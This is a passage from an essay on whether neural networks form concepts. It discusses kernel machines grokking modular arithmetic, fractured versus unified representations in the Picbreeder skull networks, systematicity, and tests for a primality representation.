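Modular arithmetic shows how much depends on the measure of similarity. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used actual kernel machines, which keep their training examples and compare new sums with them. With an ordinary kernel, accuracy on new sums modulo 61 was close to zero. The researchers then repeatedly refitted the machine to the training sums, each time giving more weight to the input features that had most affected its predictions in the previous round. The machine got every training sum right in every round, but its accuracy on new sums stayed near zero for about eight rounds before rising steeply to 100 per cent.

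By then, the weight that the learned measure gave to a pair of numbers depended only on their difference (or, in some cases, their sum). Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable weights of this kind, trained on all the sums, computes the same function as the trigonometric method. Features that stay random do not seem to be enough, since *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that models with such features do not grok these tasks.

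The final kernel machine still stores its examples, but it also has a general solution because of how it measures similarity. Similarly, the nearest-neighbour predictor for the ball got the bounce right because it measured similarity by time to impact.

### Identical output, different organisation

Networks with very different internal organisation can also produce the same output. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare two networks that draw practically the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the picture, starting from random weights in an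 equivalent architecture.

In the Picbreeder network, the skull's left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the copy, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides match only in the last layer. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, whereas changing single weights in the copy only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation unified and factored, because one mechanism handles each regularity and independent features stay separate. They call the copy's organisation fractured and entangled.

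Internal organisation can matter even when the output is right. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that two representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention, and the skull networks behave differently from each other as soon as someone changes their weights. Training also changes weights, so organisation should affect what a network can learn next.

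Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained networks on a variation of a pattern using only part of the input range, trained them back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. Then they checked the networks on the part they had left out. One of the patterns was the function |x|. A network built by hand can use a single weight k to draw k|x|, so training on positive numbers also changes the slope for negative numbers, and training back restores both. In networks that had learned |x| from examples, predictions for negative numbers deteriorated more. Picbreeder networks also forgot much less than networks trained to copy their pictures. However, the new pattern had to suit the network's organisation, since an asymmetrical pattern or too large a change in slope could break the symmetry.

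This research studied tiny networks that each draw one picture or curve, and human choices shaped the Picbreeder networks. The evidence for fracture in large models is more indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but that could be because its internal organisation had improved or because its training had covered more cases.

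Ordinary training can also make a network's internal activity more regular if it rewards regularity. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a transformer on division modulo 97 together with a second network that encouraged compressible internal activity. With the best settings, the transformer grokked in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. The step count excludes the computation used to train the second network, but the result supports a link between regular internal activity and generalisation.

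### Recombination

Which kinds of organisation count as concepts is partly a philosophical question. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that anyone who can think that a is F, and who has the idea of being G, must be able to think that a is G. For example, someone who can think that the ball is red and the square is blue must also be able to think that the ball is blue. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense.

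Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related demand in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that people who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John", and called this property systematicity. They explained it by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that can change places. They accepted that a neural network could acquire both abilities, but objected that nothing in its design ensures that a network with one also has the other.

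The 231-row table for the ball's world covers every combination, but that is not enough to meet either demand. Someone could change one row without changing any other. For Evans, the thought that the ball is blue draws on two separate abilities, one for thinking about the ball and one for thinking about blue things. The table has nothing that corresponds to either ability.

By this standard, Kang and colleagues' video networks that turned blue balls into squares had no separate concepts of colour and shape. The Othello network did better, because it found the right moves even on boards that no legal game could produce. A network can thus recombine one kind of part and not another. Kang and colleagues' experiments with falling objects also bear on systematicity. The ability to handle new groups of objects seems to have grown with the number of combinations in training, rather than following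 from knowledge of the individual objects.

### The domino that never falls

Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that tracking objects and predicting their changes, even perfectly, is not enough for understanding. One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after falling. To test whether 641 is prime, a user places 641 dominoes in a row at the input and tips over the first. The falling dominoes set off further chains, which test whether smaller numbers divide 641. A signal then runs down a "divisor stretch" if one does, or a "prime stretch" if none does.

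When the input is 641, the dominoes in the divisor stretch never fall because 641 is prime. This explanation is more useful than the one available from a model that tracks every domino, which is only that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either, and so on back through the machine.

The tracking model could still meet the working definition of conceptual structure. It might have reusable parts for dominoes and collisions that work in any arrangement, so it would predict correctly if someone added two dominoes to the input or rerouted a chain. It resembles Block's particle-by-particle imitation of a person in this respect. But it lacks a part that represents primality. A person who had that concept and knew the machine's purpose could predict the result for 643, which is also prime, without following any dominoes, and could apply the same reasoning to a machine built from marbles. So the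 model may have concepts of dominoes but not of numbers, and the question of whether it has "conceptual structure" is too vague unless we specify which concepts.

Gupta and Pruthi give two other examples. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that a reader can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. Similarly, someone could picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. Gupta and Pruthi are arguing against the view that having a world model amounts to understanding. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand such things.

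One could reply that primality is part of the state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can count as a state, no failure could show that world models fall short of understanding, and the theory explains understanding only by assuming it. This is a good objection to choosing the state after seeing the results. Researchers can instead name the property beforehand and limit the probe's complexity, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require. For a network trained to simulate domino machines, researchers could test whether a simple probe detects primality for numbers that were not in the training data, and does so better than a probe that uses only whether a number is even or divisible by 3. They could then alter what the probe reads and check whether the predictions for both stretches change. The network could fail either test, so the hypothesis that it represents primality would be testable.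 The proof and atom examples are harder to test this way because it isn't clear what internal state would represent the reason behind a step or a theory.

### Degrees, uses and tests

Concepts may also come in degrees. A child might know that 7 is prime and 8 is not, but think that 91 is prime because 7 × 13 is not in the tables the child has learned. Most people would say the child partly understands prime numbers. Similarly, a network could have a better or worse concept of a wall, depending on how many positions, angles and speeds it handles. Kumar and colleagues treat a fully unified and factored network as an ideal that may be out of reach. But saying that a network has "some" concept of a wall is uninformative without a measure, such as the share of new combinations it predicts correctly or the number of examples it needs to adjust after the wall moves.

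Another view is that having a concept means being able to do certain things with it. Gupta and Pruthi draw on the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who describes understanding a proof as a set of abilities, such as picking out the key step or giving an outline. Levesque's claim that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add is similar. The two skull networks are a problem for this view because their outputs match on every possible input. Its defenders can reply that learning is also a use of what one knows, and that the Picbreeder networks lose less when they learn something new. If so, testing a network with fixed weights is not enough to show what concepts it has.

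Each of these demands calls for a different test.

| Demand | Test that bears on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar parts combine freely | Leave combinations out of training, but include every part | Blue balls after training on red balls and blue squares |
| Related abilities depend on shared parts | Change one internal part and check every prediction that should depend on it | Single discs on the Othello board |
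| A part stands for an abstract property | Name the property beforehand, then probe for it and alter it | Primality in the domino computer |
| What the network has learned helps it learn more | Retrain on part of the range and check the rest | The slope of \|x\| for negative numbers |
| The concept is available for many uses | Set different tasks that need the same concept | Counting the discs in Othello after learning to predict moves |

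The network that learned addition modulo 113 would get mixed results on tests for having a concept of addition. It adds any two numbers correctly, including pairs absent from its training data. It also uses the same code for a number wherever that number appears, so altering the code for 70 should affect all 225 sums that contain it. But no part of the network represents the modulus separately, and there is no evidence that it could add modulo 109 without learning new circles. The network has a limited concept of addition if concepts come in degrees, but it lacks the concept if having it requires being able to use it with other moduli or to count objects.
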